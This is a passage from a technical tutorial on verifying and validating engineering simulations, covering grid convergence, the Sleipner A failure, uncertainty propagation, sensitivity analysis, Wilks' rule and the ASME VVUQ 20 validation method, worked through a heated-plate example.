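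Iteration error arises because most large simulations begin with a guess at the solution and improve it repeatedly until the analyst decides to stop. Many analysts stop when the answer hardly changes between steps, but this is misleading if progress is slow. Suppose each step removes 1% of the remaining error in the plate's temperature. When the temperature is changing by only 0.01 K per step, it is still about 1 K away from the value it is approaching. It is better to put the current numbers back into the program's equations and see how far they are from balancing. Numerical analysts call this imbalance the residual, and Roy found that it tracked the real iteration error closely in a wide range of fluid problems.

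Roy recommends keeping both round-off and iteration error at least 100 times smaller than the grid error when calculating the order of accuracy from a grid study. Grid error is generally the largest of the three, and the remaining work is to estimate it.

### Estimating the grid error for the plate

The engineers run their program for the test load of 8,000 W/m² on three grids, each twice as fine as the last. The peak temperature rises are 88.0, 82.0 and 80.5 K. With no exact solution they cannot use the formula for the observed order given earlier, but they can use the differences between the runs. If T₁, T₂ and T₃ are the results on the fine, medium and coarse grids, and each grid is r times as fine as the one before, then

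p = ln[(T₃ − T₂) / (T₂ − T₁)] / ln r = ln(6.0/1.5) / ln 2 = 2

The program uses a second-order method, so this is the order it should have. The engineers can then estimate the result on an infinitely fine grid by Richardson extrapolation:

T₀ = T₁ + (T₁ − T₂) / (rᵖ − 1) = 80.5 − 1.5/3 = 80.0 K

If the error falls by a factor of four at each refinement, the last step, from 82.0 to 80.5, removed three quarters of the medium grid's error. The remaining quarter is a third of that 1.5 K change, or 0.5 K. Lewis Fry Richardson used this idea in 1910 to improve his hand calculations of the stresses in a masonry dam.

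The difference between two grids is a poor measure of error by itself, although people often report it as if it were one. Roy shows that a 5% difference can correspond to an error of 0.71% for a third-order method with the grid spacing halved, or 9.1% for a first-order method with the spacing reduced by a factor of 1.5. Anyone could also make the difference look tiny by barely changing the grid. Roache (1994), in *Perspective*, proposed the grid convergence index (GCI) so that authors would report grid studies in a uniform way. In kelvin, it is

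GCI = Fₛ × |T₂ − T₁| / (rᵖ − 1)

Dividing by T₁ gives the usual percentage form. Fₛ is a safety factor, and Roy explains that setting it to 1 would give only about 50% confidence, because the true value is as likely to lie beyond the extrapolated one as short of it. Roache recommended 3 when the analyst has two grids and must assume the order, and 1.25 when three grids confirm the order. For the plate, the index is 1.25 × 1.5/3, or about 0.63 K, which is 0.8% of the temperature rise. The support for 1.25 is empirical. In one study that Roy cites, it worked well on the finer grids in a wide range of flow problems, each run on at least sixteen grids.

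Many engineers want a standard uncertainty, which they can combine with the uncertainty of a measurement. If the index marks a 95% range and the error follows a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, the standard uncertainty is half the index, or about 0.31 K. Both assumptions are doubtful. Roy says that specialists disagree about which safety factor gives 95%, and Roy and Oberkampf object to treating numerical error as random. The 0.31 K is therefore a convention, but for the plate it is small enough that the choice of convention hardly matters.

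With h held constant, the program's temperatures and their errors rise in proportion to the heat load. At the working load of 12,000 W/m², the index is therefore about 0.94 K and the standard uncertainty about 0.47 K, both within the 5 K the engineers had allowed for the model's error. If they had used only the coarse grid, its 88.0 K would have become 132 K at the working load, over the 130 K limit, and they might have rejected a plate that meets the limit under their own equations. The National Research Council advises analysts to verify solutions over the full range of inputs they will use later, and ideally to make the numerical error small compared with the other uncertainties.

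*Examining Spatial (Grid) Convergence*, a tutorial from the NASA-hosted NPARC Alliance, compares three grids for a supersonic air inlet by their pressure recovery, a measure of how well the inlet preserves the air's pressure. From the coarsest grid to the finest, the recoveries were 0.96178, 0.96854 and 0.97050. The observed order was 1.79 instead of 2, probably because of factors such as stretched grids and shock waves. The extrapolated value was 0.97130 and the grid convergence index was 0.10%. The tutorial suggests building the finest grid first and then deleting every other line to get the coarser ones.

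### When the grids are too coarse

The calculation assumes that the grids are in the asymptotic range, where they are fine enough for the leading error term to dominate. On coarser grids the other terms also matter, and they may reinforce or cancel the leading one. This is sometimes obvious, as when the temperature rises from one grid to the next and then falls, and the formula for p requires the logarithm of a negative number.

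Results can be dangerously misleading when they appear to converge on a wrong value. Suppose the three runs had given 84.0, 83.0 and 82.9 K while the true solution was still 80.0 K. The observed order would be 3.3 and the index only 0.014 K, although the error in the last result would be 2.9 K. Using the theoretical order of 2 would raise the index only to 0.04 K. The only warning would be that the observed order is too high for a second-order method.

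The NPARC Alliance tutorial also recommends computing the index for the coarse pair of grids and for the fine pair, then checking that the ratio of the first to rᵖ times the second is close to 1. In its example the ratio is 1.002, which it gives as evidence that the solutions are well within the asymptotic range. But this check can hardly fail, because p is calculated from the same three results. Substituting the formula for p always reduces the ratio to T₁/T₂, the fine result divided by the medium one, which is 0.97050/0.96854 in the tutorial's example. The bad plate runs above would pass with a ratio of 82.9/83.0, or 0.999.

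Roy's version of the check is a real test because it uses the theoretical order. Extrapolating from the two finest grids gives an error for each grid, and dividing those errors by 1, 4 and 16 should produce three equal numbers. The original plate runs give 0.5 K for all three, while the bad runs give 0.03, 0.03 and 0.07 K. Roy applied the check to the heating of a sharp cone at eight times the speed of sound, and the three numbers agreed except where the flow became turbulent.

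Reaching the asymptotic range can take a great deal of computing time. Lockard, a NASA researcher, cites a 1998 review which found that simulations of steady flow often need an error as small as 0.1% before they show the expected order. For many practical simulations, the error estimate therefore becomes trustworthy only once the error is too small to matter. Ten years after Roy's review, Phillips and Roy (2014) compared several variants of the index and again noted that Richardson extrapolation is accurate only on sufficiently fine grids. Outside that range, Roy writes, the estimate may be effectively random and no safety factor is certain to be large enough. An analyst who can't run a finer grid should say that the error is unknown and look for another check on the quantity that matters.

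### The Sleipner A platform

On 23 August 1991, contractors were lowering the concrete base of a Norwegian gas platform, Sleipner A, into a fjord near Stavanger so that they could float its deck into place. A wall failed when the base was about five metres short of the planned depth. Almost 1,000 tonnes of water a minute poured in, according to Draugen Industriminne's *The Sleipner sinking and Draugen* (2018), and the structure sank about 18 minutes later. All 22 people on board escaped unhurt. The base had cost $180 million, and Collins, Vecchio and colleagues (2000), in *Failure of an Offshore Platform*, put the total loss at about $700 million.

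The base was a cluster of 24 hollow cylinders. The small triangular gaps between them, called tricells, were open at the top and filled with seawater, so their walls had to withstand the water pressure. The designers calculated the forces in these walls with the finite element method, which divides a structure into small blocks, called elements, and calculates the forces in each one. Oil & Gas Journal's *Statoil Cites Design Errors in Sleipner Structure Loss* (1991) reports that they used 23,000 elements, but that the calculated shear forces (those tending to slice through the wall) were 47% below the correct values where the structure failed. Later accounts put the shortfall at between 43% and 47%. SINTEF, the research institute that advised the investigators, attributed it to an inaccurate finite element approximation made with NASTRAN, a widely used program. This could have happened without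 a bug in the program, so even perfect code verification might not have prevented it.

Wackers (2004), in *Resonating Cultures*, describes how the mesh got that way. The designers had thinned the walls to save weight, which left the tricell walls too long for their thickness. They filled in the sharp corners with concrete, which shortened the walls but also reduced the number of elements along each from six to four. They judged that the reduction would not affect accuracy. Some elements were skewed, by 13 and 26 degrees, and an outside verifier was concerned about irregular shapes. The team reviewed them and corrected several elsewhere but left those in the tricells. This was partly because, according to a handbook, skews up to 45 degrees generally gave good results, and partly because an earlier platform had used similar elements in another part of its structure.

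Wackers concludes from this that there was no error, only competent engineers optimising a design within the rules of the time. This fairly describes how the decision looked to them, and it usefully corrects the idea that someone was simply careless. But a simple calculation could have measured the error in the shear force, which a rule about angles and the survival of another platform could not do. Under even pressure, half the load on the wall passes through each end. NAFEMS's *The Sleipner Incident* (2016) does this calculation for a simplified tricell and gets an exact shear force of 2.5 newtons for a pressure of one newton per square metre. Wackers quotes a professor who thought any second-year student with a slide rule would have noticed the problem.

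NAFEMS also shows how much the result depends on the way an analyst extracts it. The forces at the corners of the elements gave the exact shear even on the coarsest mesh. Averaging the stresses inside the elements gave the wrong sign on one side of the critical section with coarse meshes, and even on the finest mesh, results from the two sides differed by about 20%. In a simpler model of the wall alone, one calculated bending force got worse when the mesh went from two elements along each edge to four, so an engineer who tested only those two meshes could have drawn the wrong conclusion about whether refinement helped. The reconstruction is two-dimensional, so it illustrates the mechanism but doesn't prove exactly what happened in 1991.

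The mesh was only part of the cause. The steel reinforcement in the corners was badly arranged, and the rules for calculating the wall's strength overestimated it. Collins and colleagues report that those rules predicted failure under 120 metres of water. The wall failed at about 65 metres, and a more careful analysis afterwards predicted 62. The intended safety factor of 1.5 required the wall to survive 105 metres. If the 120-metre figure rests on the correct forces, the wall would have passed the strength check even with a perfect mesh. Statoil's investigators also concluded that correct forces alone would not have produced a correct design, because the joint needed its own detailed analysis.

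The same analysis error had affected Draugen, another platform under construction, and Shell halted work on its base for about three months while it commissioned independent calculations. Sleipner's owners could not wait for the software to be corrected, since lost gas production might have cost $1 million a day. Their engineers designed the replacement by hand, using the slide-rule methods of the first such platforms. By the time the new computer results arrived, the whole design was complete and the builders had finished most of the structure.

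## Carrying uncertain inputs through to the result

The grid study left a numerical error of less than one kelvin in the plate's temperature rise. But every run used a heat flux of 8,000 W/m² and a heat-transfer coefficient of 100 W/m²K, and the engineers do not know either value exactly. They still have to find out how much errors in these two values could change the temperature rise, a step called propagating the uncertainty.

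The analyst lists the uncertain inputs and gives each one a probability distribution or a range. The analyst then runs the model many times with different input values, producing an ensemble of runs, and summarises the outputs, for instance by their average, their spread and the share that break a limit. Roy and Oberkampf advise treating an input as uncertain unless there is strong evidence that its uncertainty barely affects any output that matters. The list of inputs should also cover the simulated object's shape and surroundings.

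Suppose the power meter on the plate's heater gives q a standard uncertainty of 1%, and separate measurements of the air flow give h a standard uncertainty of 1.6%. A standard uncertainty is one standard deviation, and NIST, the US measurement institute, asks for at least that much information about each input to a measurement. The plate formula is simple enough to do without an ensemble. At the test load, an error of 1% in q changes the temperature rise by 1% of 80 K, or 0.8 K, and an error of 1.6% in h changes it by 1.28 K. If the two errors are unrelated, their squares add:

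√(0.8² + 1.28²) = √2.28 ≈ 1.5 K

At the working load of 12,000 W/m² all these figures increase by half, so the prediction is 120 K with a standard uncertainty of about 2.3 K. This is more than four standard uncertainties below the 130 K limit.

This shortcut works when the uncertainties are small and the output changes almost linearly with the inputs. If h had a standard uncertainty of 16%, lowering h by two standard uncertainties would give 118 K at the test load, and raising it by two would give 61 K. These values are 38 K above and 19 K below the central estimate, so a single "plus or minus" figure would mislead. Analysts also can't work out the response of most codes by hand, so they run the code many times.

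### Where the input distributions come from

Analysts get input distributions from measurements of the system or similar ones, from other models, and from experts. If they know only an input's minimum, maximum and mean, they can still calculate limits within which its distribution must lie, without assuming its shape (Ferson, Kreinovich and colleagues, 2003, *Constructing Probability Boxes and Dempster-Shafer Structures*).

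How much the shape of the input distributions matters depends on the question. Mui and Kozlowski (2017), in *Confirmation of Wilks' Method with TRACE Modeling of BWR Spray Cooling*, simulated a test of emergency water sprays on reactor fuel with 31 uncertain inputs. They ran the code 1,000 times with flat distributions, in which every value in a range is equally likely, and 1,000 times with bell-shaped ones of comparable variance. Switching from flat to bell-shaped distributions raised the temperature that 95% of runs stayed below by only 11 °C, from 1,054 °C to 1,065 °C, but raised the temperature of the hottest run by 81 °C, from 1,092 °C to 1,173 °C.

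Analysts also have to decide whether the inputs vary together, but they often skip this step. Ferson (1996), in *What Monte Carlo Methods Cannot Do*, multiplies two quantities whose distributions are known precisely and asks how often the product exceeds 14. If the quantities are independent, the answer is 6.5%. If their relationship is unknown, it could be anything from zero to 25%. For the plate, a fault that made the engineers overestimate q and underestimate h could raise the combined uncertainty from 1.5 K to as much as 2.1 K. If it made them overestimate both, the errors would partly cancel, and the uncertainty could fall to 0.5 K.

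### Why a flat distribution does not represent ignorance

When analysts know only that an input lies between two values, many give it a flat distribution. This follows an idea that goes back to Laplace, that values should be treated as equally likely if there is no reason to favour one over another. Ferson's simplest objection uses the product of two such inputs. If A is between 0.2 and 0.4 and B is between 0.3 and 0.5, we know only that their product is between 0.06 and 0.2. Flat distributions for A and B give a product that is usually near the middle of that range, although the ranges alone give no reason to think the extremes are rare.

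The choice of variable also changes the answer. Suppose the engineers know only that h is between 50 and 150. A flat distribution for h gives a 50% chance that h is below 100. But they could equally describe the air by its thermal resistance, 1/h, and a flat distribution for 1/h gives a 75% chance that h is below 100. They know the same thing in both cases, so neither figure simply expresses their ignorance.

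The damage is worst when analysts mix this kind of uncertainty with real variation. Suppose nobody has measured h for the plate, and the supplier promises only that it is between 90 and 110. The heat flux q varies from hour to hour around 12,000 W/m² with a standard deviation of 1%. A flat distribution for h, combined with the variation in q, gives about an 88% chance of staying within 130 K. But h has one true average value, which the engineers don't know. If it is 90, the plate will be over the limit more than 99% of the time, and if it is 110, practically never. The 88% therefore doesn't mean that the plate will overheat about one hour in eight. It combines the epistemic uncertainty in h with the aleatory variation in q, without showing how much each contributes.

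### Probability boxes

A probability box, or p-box, keeps the two kinds of uncertainty separate. The analyst picks one possible value of h, say 90, and runs the model for many random values of q to get a curve showing the probability that the temperature stays below any given figure. The analyst then repeats this for other values of h up to 110, and the outer edges of all the curves form the box. This is called double-loop or nested sampling. A decision-maker who needs 95% assurance uses the less favourable edge of the box. For the plate, the probability of staying within 130 K is between 0.6% and 100%, so the engineers need to measure h. If they could narrow h to between 95 and 105, the probability would be at least 99.8%, and they could go ahead without knowing h any better.

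Roy and Balch (2012), in *A Holistic Approach to Uncertainty Quantification with Application to Supersonic Nozzle Thrust*, show how a flat distribution can overstate a design's margin. Their nozzle has to produce at least 2,600 newtons of thrust with 95% confidence. The supply pressure varies randomly. The effective radius at the exit depends on whether the thin layer of air along the wall is smooth or turbulent, which nobody knows, so they give it a range. With a flat distribution over that range, the thrust that the nozzle achieves with 95% confidence is 2,688.8 N. With nested sampling it is between 2,647.6 and 2,714.4 N, and a careful engineer has to use the lower figure. After subtracting 36.8 N for grid error, the margin is about 11 N with nested sampling and 52 N with the flat distribution, before any allowance for faults in the model.

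The calculation used 20 values of the radius and 100 of the pressure for each, or 2,000 runs. This multiplication of runs is the method's main drawback. Putting the unknown input in the outer loop assumes that it is fixed, or at least unrelated to the random inputs. Reversing the loops allows for an unknown relationship between them and can give a wider box.

Bayesian statisticians would defend the 88% as a degree of belief, since an engineer deciding about one plate today needs a single number. Engineers also usually know more than two end points. If they think 100 is a likelier value of h than 90, a range discards that knowledge, and with a dozen such inputs the edges of the box can describe combinations that nobody believes in. These are good reasons to use distributions for epistemic inputs when there is something to base them on, but not to merge the loops. An analyst can draw h from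 a distribution of beliefs in the outer loop and still show the separate curves, so that readers can see how much another measurement would reduce the spread.

### Monte Carlo and Latin hypercube sampling

The simplest way to run the ensemble is Monte Carlo sampling, in which the computer draws every input at random from its distribution, runs the model, and repeats. The error in the average falls as one over the square root of the number of runs. For the plate at the test load, where the spread is 1.5 K, 100 runs give the average to within about 0.15 K, and 10,000 runs give it to within about 0.015 K. Rare events need more runs, and estimating a one-in-a-thousand probability to within about 10% of its value takes roughly 100,000. However, the error does not depend on the number of uncertain inputs, and the method needs no assumption about how the model behaves. Monte Carlo is the right choice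 when each run takes little computing time, or when there are many inputs and a rough answer will do.

Latin hypercube sampling spreads the runs more evenly than ordinary random sampling. For ten runs, the analyst cuts each input's distribution into ten slices of equal probability, draws one value from each slice, and pairs the values of different inputs at random. The sample therefore always includes the lowest tenth of h's distribution, which ten ordinary random runs would miss about 35% of the time. The gain is large when the inputs affect the output separately, as for the plate, and small when the effects depend on combinations of inputs. Each run takes no more computing time, so the method is a sensible default when the analyst can do tens or hundreds of runs. The main inconvenience is that the analyst has to choose the number of runs in advance, because adding a few later spoils the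 even spacing.

### Polynomials, emulators and the curse of dimensionality

If a run takes a day on a supercomputer, even a few hundred runs may be too many. Analysts can instead use a small number of runs to build a surrogate, a fast approximation of the model, and sample the surrogate as often as necessary.

Polynomial chaos uses a polynomial in the uncertain inputs as the surrogate. For the plate, let a and b be the errors in q and h, measured in standard uncertainties, so that each follows a standard bell curve. To second order, the temperature rise at the test load is

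ΔT ≈ 80.02 + 0.80a − 1.28b + 0.02(b² − 1) − 0.013ab

The terms after the first average to zero and are uncorrelated with one another, so the mean is 80.02 K and the variance is the sum of the variances of the other terms. Here the analyst can derive the coefficients by algebra, but with a real code the analyst runs the model at chosen inputs and fits the coefficients to the results. In stochastic collocation, a closely related method, the analyst runs the model on a carefully chosen grid of points and passes a polynomial exactly through the results. When the output varies smoothly, both methods can match the accuracy of thousands of random runs with a few dozen, but they do badly when the output jumps.

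Grids also need many more runs as inputs are added. With three values of each input, a grid needs nine runs for two inputs, and each further input triples the number. Mathematicians call this the curse of dimensionality. The table compares the number of runs for different methods. The polynomial figure is the minimum needed to fit every coefficient up to third order, and the emulator figure follows a common rule of thumb of ten runs per input.

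| Uncertain inputs | Full grid, three values each | Third-order polynomial | Gaussian-process emulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 10 | 20 |
| 5 | 243 | 56 | 50 |
| 10 | 59,049 | 286 | 100 |
| 31 | about 618 trillion | 5,984 | 310 |

Sparse grids need fewer simulation runs because they leave out most of the points in a full grid, but the number of runs still grows as inputs are added. Roy and Balch judged polynomial chaos useful for fewer than five or ten inputs, and found ordinary sampling more robust beyond that.

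A Gaussian-process emulator assumes that similar inputs give similar outputs. Giacomini and Díez (2026), in *Surrogates for Physics-based and Data-driven Modelling of Parametric Systems*, explain that it treats the output at every point as a random variable with a bell-shaped distribution. It reproduces the runs already done, and between them it gives an estimate with an error bar that widens with distance from the nearest run. This makes it attractive when each run takes so much computing time that only a few dozen to a few hundred are feasible. The computation needed to fit it grows roughly as the cube of the number of runs, so it suits small ensembles better than large ones.

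The emulator's error bars depend on the assumption that the model's output varies smoothly with its inputs. If the air flow over the plate turns turbulent at some speed, the temperature will drop sharply there, and an emulator with no run near that speed will predict a gradual change with a narrow error bar. Analysts should hold back some runs of the full model and check the emulator against them. Neural networks can also serve as surrogates and need their own checks, which a later section covers.

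Adaptive sampling uses the results of earlier runs to choose the next one. One method runs the model wherever the emulator's error bar is widest. If the question is about a limit, concentrating runs near that limit is better. At the working load, the plate reaches 130 K when h is about 92, so a run there is more informative than one at 110. Other adaptive methods add points only for the inputs that turn out to matter. Analysts used this approach to make a sensitivity study of the CovidSim epidemic code computationally feasible. All of these methods can miss an important region if it appeared unimportant in the early runs.

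Giacomini and Díez doubt that a thorough and fair comparison of surrogate methods is possible, because each does well on different problems. The practical approach is to count the inputs, work out how many simulation runs are feasible, choose a surrogate that can be built with that many runs, and test it on runs that were not used to build it.

### Which inputs matter

Sensitivity analysis divides the variation in the output among the inputs. The usual measures are Sobol indices. An input's first-order index is the share of the output's variance that would disappear, on average, if somebody learned that input's true value. Its total index is the share that would remain, on average, if somebody learned all the others. In symbols, for output Y and input Xᵢ,

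Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / Var(Y)

Tᵢ = E[Var(Y | all inputs except Xᵢ)] / Var(Y)

where E is an average and Var a variance. *Monte Carlo estimators of first-and total-orders Sobol' indices* (2020) explains what each is for. The first-order index identifies the input most worth measuring better, and the total index identifies inputs that the analyst can fix at a single value because they hardly matter.

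For the plate, the variance at the test load is 2.28 K², of which q contributes 0.64 and h contributes 1.64, so their first-order indices are about 28% and 72%. The total indices are almost the same because the polynomial term containing both errors is tiny. A perfect power meter would reduce the 1.5 K uncertainty only to 1.28 K, while perfect knowledge of h would reduce it to 0.8 K, so the engineers should spend their money on the air flow.

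First-order and total indices can differ greatly. Suppose two adjustable settings, X and Y, each vary evenly between 0 and 1, and the output is the squared mismatch (X + Y − 1)², a function that Roy and Balch use for another purpose. Each setting has a total index of 6/7 but a first-order index of only 1/7, because knowing the value of one setting tells an analyst little about the mismatch. An analyst who looked only at first-order indices might fix both settings as unimportant and remove all the variation in the output. The common practice of changing one input at a time can also miss the effect of changing both. Starting from X = Y = 0.5, moving either setting alone never raises the output above 0.25, but moving both can raise it to 1.

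Interactions like this are common, at least in artificial tests. *A comprehensive comparison of total-order estimators for global sensitivity analysis* (2020) generated random functions with between 3 and 100 inputs. The first-order indices typically added up to about 0.8, so interactions accounted for about a fifth of the variance. On average, only 10–20% of inputs had a total index above 0.05. This suggests that only a few inputs in a long list may matter much, although random functions may not behave like real codes.

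The standard sampling method for calculating Sobol indices takes N × (k + 2) runs for k inputs, where N is often 1,000 or more. With 31 inputs and N = 1,000, that is 33,000 runs, so analysts usually calculate the indices from a surrogate. A polynomial chaos surrogate gives them with almost no further computation, because its terms already divide the variance among the inputs and their interactions.

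Sobol indices depend on the input distributions as well as the model. If better measurements halved the uncertainty in h to 0.8%, q would account for 61% of the output variance and h for 39%, so the power meter would be the next thing to improve.

### The 59-run rule

Sometimes the analyst doesn't need the whole distribution, only a figure that the output will rarely exceed. Samuel Wilks published a method for finding one in 1941 that needs few model runs. If the analyst runs the model 59 times with random inputs, they can be 95% confident that at least 95% of all possible results lie below the largest one.

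The proof is short. Call the value that 95% of results stay below the 95th percentile. Each random run has a 95% chance of falling below it. If the runs are independent, the chance that all 59 do so is 0.95⁵⁹, or 0.048. The chance that at least one run lands above it, and therefore that the largest does, is

1 − 0.95⁵⁹ = 0.952

With 58 runs, the confidence of covering 95% of results is 0.949, just short of 0.95. For any other target, the analyst finds the smallest number of runs N for which 1 − γᴺ reaches the required confidence, where γ is the share of results to cover. *Sampling strategy and statistical analysis for radioactive waste characterization* (2019) lists 29 runs for covering 90% of results with 95% confidence, and 299 runs for covering 99% with the same confidence.

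The argument doesn't depend on the number of inputs or the shape of the output's distribution, so 59 runs are enough for two inputs or for two hundred. Reactor safety analysts rely on the rule in licensing. Mui and Kozlowski tested it on their two sets of 1,000 spray-cooling runs by repeatedly drawing 59 results at random from each set. The largest result exceeded the set's 95th percentile in 949 of 1,000 draws from one set and 948 from the other, against an expected 952. These differences are well within chance, but the theorem holds for any code, so the exercise mainly confirms that they drew the runs properly.

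With so few runs, the limit is erratic and usually too high. Hallee and Metzroth (2017), in *Evaluation of Wilks’ One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods*, found that for a bell-shaped output the 95th percentile is 1.645 standard deviations above the mean, but the largest of 59 runs is on average 2.313 above it. For the plate at its working load, the limit would average about 125.2 K, while the 95th percentile is about 123.7 K. They recommended 153 runs for their laboratory's safety code, with the fourth-largest result as the limit, which gives the same guarantee and overshoots by about half as much.

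Pál and Makai (2013), in *Remarks on the statistical aspects of the safety analysis*, object that the result is not repeatable. If two teams each do 59 runs, either is equally likely to get the higher maximum. They drew 1,000 sets of 59 values from a skewed distribution whose 95th percentile is about 28. About 940 of the maxima exceeded it, as the theory predicts, but they ranged from 22 to 132. With a safety limit of 40, about 60% of the sets would have passed. The guarantee is sound, but it applies to the procedure and not to any particular maximum. It also no longer holds if an analyst does several sets and reports the lowest maximum. With three sets of 59, the confidence falls from 95% to about 86%.

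Pál and Makai instead count how many results stay within the limit, regardless of their size. If all 59 do, the analyst can be 95% confident that at least 95% of outcomes are within the limit. This method extends easily to several outputs, because a run passes only if every output is within its limit. The largest-value method needs a different formula when two or more outputs have limits, as Pál and Makai had already pointed out in *Statistical considerations on safety analysis* (2005). With two outputs, it requires 93 runs instead of 59.

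The rule gives no information about how bad the remaining 5% of outcomes are. *Targeted search shows that random-device testing underestimates worst-case error* (2026), a study of simulated wave-based computing devices, makes this point about random testing in general. Testing 1,000 random devices without a failure is still compatible with a failure rate of 0.37%, and would not show how severe the failures would be. An analyst concerned about the worst case should search for it by using an optimiser to push the output as high as the inputs allow.

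The simple formula also requires random, independent runs, so it does not apply to Latin hypercube or adaptive samples. Analysts cannot just discard runs that crash, since the code may be crashing on the hottest cases. Most importantly, the 95% refers to the model's outputs under the assumed input distributions. If h really falls to 90 as the plate heats up, as in the rival model, the largest of 59 runs with h near 100 will still be around 125 K, but the plate will reach 133 K.

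### Software

Several free and commercial packages automate the routine parts of this work. Mui and Kozlowski used Dakota, from Sandia National Laboratories, which wrote the input files, launched the reactor code and ranked the inputs. EasyVVUQ, a Python library described in *VECMAtk* (Groen, Arabnejad and colleagues, 2021), works with an existing simulation without changing its code. The user specifies how to write the simulation's input files and read its outputs. The library then chooses the samples, collects the results in a database and analyses them, using methods that include polynomial chaos, stochastic collocation and Sobol indices. Other tools run the simulations, often thousands at a time on a supercomputer. The library keeps a log so that a campaign can resume after a failure. According to SEAVEA's *VVUQ*, the toolkit that now includes EasyVVUQ also has a package for Gaussian-process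 emulators and a web interface for users who prefer not to write scripts.

These packages make it easy to produce a credible-looking spread from poor inputs. EasyVVUQ will propagate a 1.6% uncertainty in h in the same way whether the figure came from a week of measurements or a guess, so the analyst should report the source of every input distribution along with the result.

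## Comparing the simulation with experiments

The limit of about 125 K that the engineers got from 59 runs describes their model. The real plate may behave differently, and they have to measure one to find out by how much. Eça's *On the Challenges of Validation Exercises of Viscous Flow Simulations* quotes the rule "no experimental data, no Validation" from ASME's standard for fluid flow and heat transfer. Policy models often cannot meet this rule because the conditions assumed in a projection may never occur. The section on pandemics discusses this difficulty.

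The engineers already have one test, in which the temperature rose 80 K, but it is weak evidence. They used a single sensor in the middle of the plate, which may not be the hottest spot, and nobody measured the air speed. If they used the result to work out h, they cannot also use it to test the formula.

### What makes a good validation experiment

*Validation* (Roy and Oberkampf, 2012) defines a validation experiment as one whose main purpose is to assess how well a model predicts. Most experiments have other purposes, and their records may omit values that a simulation needs as inputs. For example, someone studying how air cools hot metal may not record the room temperature or the surface finish. Old published data are therefore often a poor test of a simulation.

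Roy and Oberkampf want experimenters and modellers to design the test together and simulate it before running it. Simulating the plate first shows the engineers where the hottest spot should be, so they know where to put their sensors. The sensitivity analysis showed that h matters more than q, so they should take the most care over the air flow.

The experimenters then measure everything that the simulation needs as input, including the heater's output across the plate and the speed and temperature of the air. If the test conditions differ from the simulated ones and nobody notices, the difference will look like a fault in the model. Eça considers it nearly impossible to make the conditions identical. For example, Eça, Kerkvliet and Toxopeus (2025) point out in *On the Challenges of Validation Exercises of Two-Dimensional Models* that a two-dimensional simulation can never strictly match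 a real test. In *Assessment Criteria for Computational Fluid Dynamics Model Validation Experiments*, Oberkampf (2017) grades wind-tunnel tests on four levels of completeness for each kind of information, such as fluid properties and test conditions. The standard is the detail that the most demanding flow simulations would need, which Oberkampf calls an extraordinary requirement.

Modellers and experimenters must also process their results in the same way. Experimenters often infer a fluid's friction on a wall from speeds measured some distance away, while a simulation usually calculates it directly at the wall. Eça warns that such a mismatch can lead to misleading conclusions about the model.

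The comparison should be blind, meaning that the experimenters give the modellers the measured inputs but withhold the results until the modellers have made their prediction. Otherwise the modellers can easily adjust the model until its answer fits, as Park and Lee did with friction. A later section describes the blind challenges that materials researchers run on fracture. A bad blind prediction may come from the analyst's mistakes rather than from the model, so it helps to have several teams predict the same test.

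Experimenters estimate the uncertainty of their measurements. The National Research Council recommends repeating the test, which shows how much the results scatter. But a badly calibrated sensor will bias every repeat in the same way, so the experimenters also need to check the sensor against a different instrument.

Roy and Oberkampf recommend measuring a range of outputs, from overall quantities to local ones. Once the plate's temperature settles, the total heat leaving it equals the heat entering it, so measuring that total would test almost nothing about the model. The average temperature tests h, and the peak temperature also tests how the program calculates the spread of heat across the plate.

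### From single phenomena to the full system

Engineers usually test simpler cases before the whole system. For an aircraft's air inlet, the NPARC Alliance recommends doing this in phases. The first phase uses unit problems, which isolate one piece of the physics in a simple shape, such as air flowing over a flat plate. Next, benchmark cases use fairly simple hardware to represent one key feature of the inlet. Later phases add more complicated shapes and interactions.

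For the heated plate, the engineers might first measure h on a bare plate in a wind tunnel, then test a plate with its bolts, and then one inside the machine, where other hot parts warm the air.

Tests near the bottom of this hierarchy are cheap, and experimenters can measure nearly every input accurately, but these tests cannot show how the parts affect one another. A test of the whole machine includes those interactions, but it is expensive, its inputs are harder to measure, and errors in different parts of the model may cancel. For example, if the simulation overestimates both h and the temperature of the air inside the machine, the two errors could offset each other and the predicted plate temperature could still be right. Agreement with experiments at every level is therefore much stronger evidence for the model than agreement at the top alone.

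The tests also have to resemble the intended use. ASME's *Introduction to VVUQ* (2025) gives the example of a traffic model, which planners should check against data from rush hour, not from a quiet Sunday morning.

### Testing a smaller rig

Sometimes engineers can only test a smaller version of the system. They cannot break the main coolant pipe of a working nuclear reactor as an experiment, for example, so they build smaller test facilities. They then have to work out whether and how a facility's behaviour differs from the reactor's. The ASME standard VVUQ 30.1 covers this scaling analysis for nuclear systems.

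Experimenters usually match ratios instead of sizes. The pattern of air flow over a plate depends mainly on the Reynolds number, which is the air speed times the plate's length, divided by the air's kinematic viscosity (its viscosity per unit density). A half-size plate therefore needs air moving twice as fast. The flow then has the same pattern, but the heat transfer coefficient h doubles from 100 to 200 W/m²K, because the same temperature difference acts across a layer of air half as thick. To reach the same 80 K difference, the heater has to supply 16,000 W/m² instead of 8,000.

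But matching one ratio usually prevents another from matching. Radiation per square metre depends on the plate's temperature and surface finish, not its size. A matt black plate that is 80 K hotter than a 20 °C room radiates about 680 W/m². That is 8.5% of the heat the air carries away from the full-size plate, but about 4% for the half-size one. A model that ignores radiation would therefore appear more accurate on the half-size rig than it would be for the full-size plate. Engineers should use scaling analysis to find such distortions before the test, so that they can correct for them or test the distorted effect separately.

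### The ASME VVUQ 20 method

Suppose the engineers now run a proper validation experiment at 8,000 W/m². The program, on its finest grid, predicts a peak temperature rise of S = 80.5 K. The sensors then show D = 84.0 K. The method in ASME's *Standard for Verification and Validation in Computational Fluid Dynamics and Heat Transfer* (2009), which ASME now calls VVUQ 20, starts from the comparison error:

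E = S − D = 80.5 − 84.0 = −3.5 K

This is not yet the model's error, because other errors contribute to it. The 3rd Workshop on CFD Uncertainty Analysis (2008), which used a simplified version of the method, wrote the comparison error as

E = δ_model + δ_num + δ_input − δ_D

where the terms on the right are the errors from the model, the numerical solution, the inputs and the data. Nobody knows the last three, or they would correct for them, but the engineers have estimated how large each is likely to be. The numerical standard uncertainty is 0.31 K, the input uncertainty is 1.5 K, and the sensors have a standard uncertainty of 1.0 K. If these errors are independent, their squares add to give the validation uncertainty:

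u_val = √(0.31² + 1.5² + 1.0²) = 1.83 K

If the errors also follow bell curves, there is about a 95% chance that the model's error lies within E ± 2u_val, or between −7.2 and +0.2 K, where a negative error means the predicted temperature is too low.

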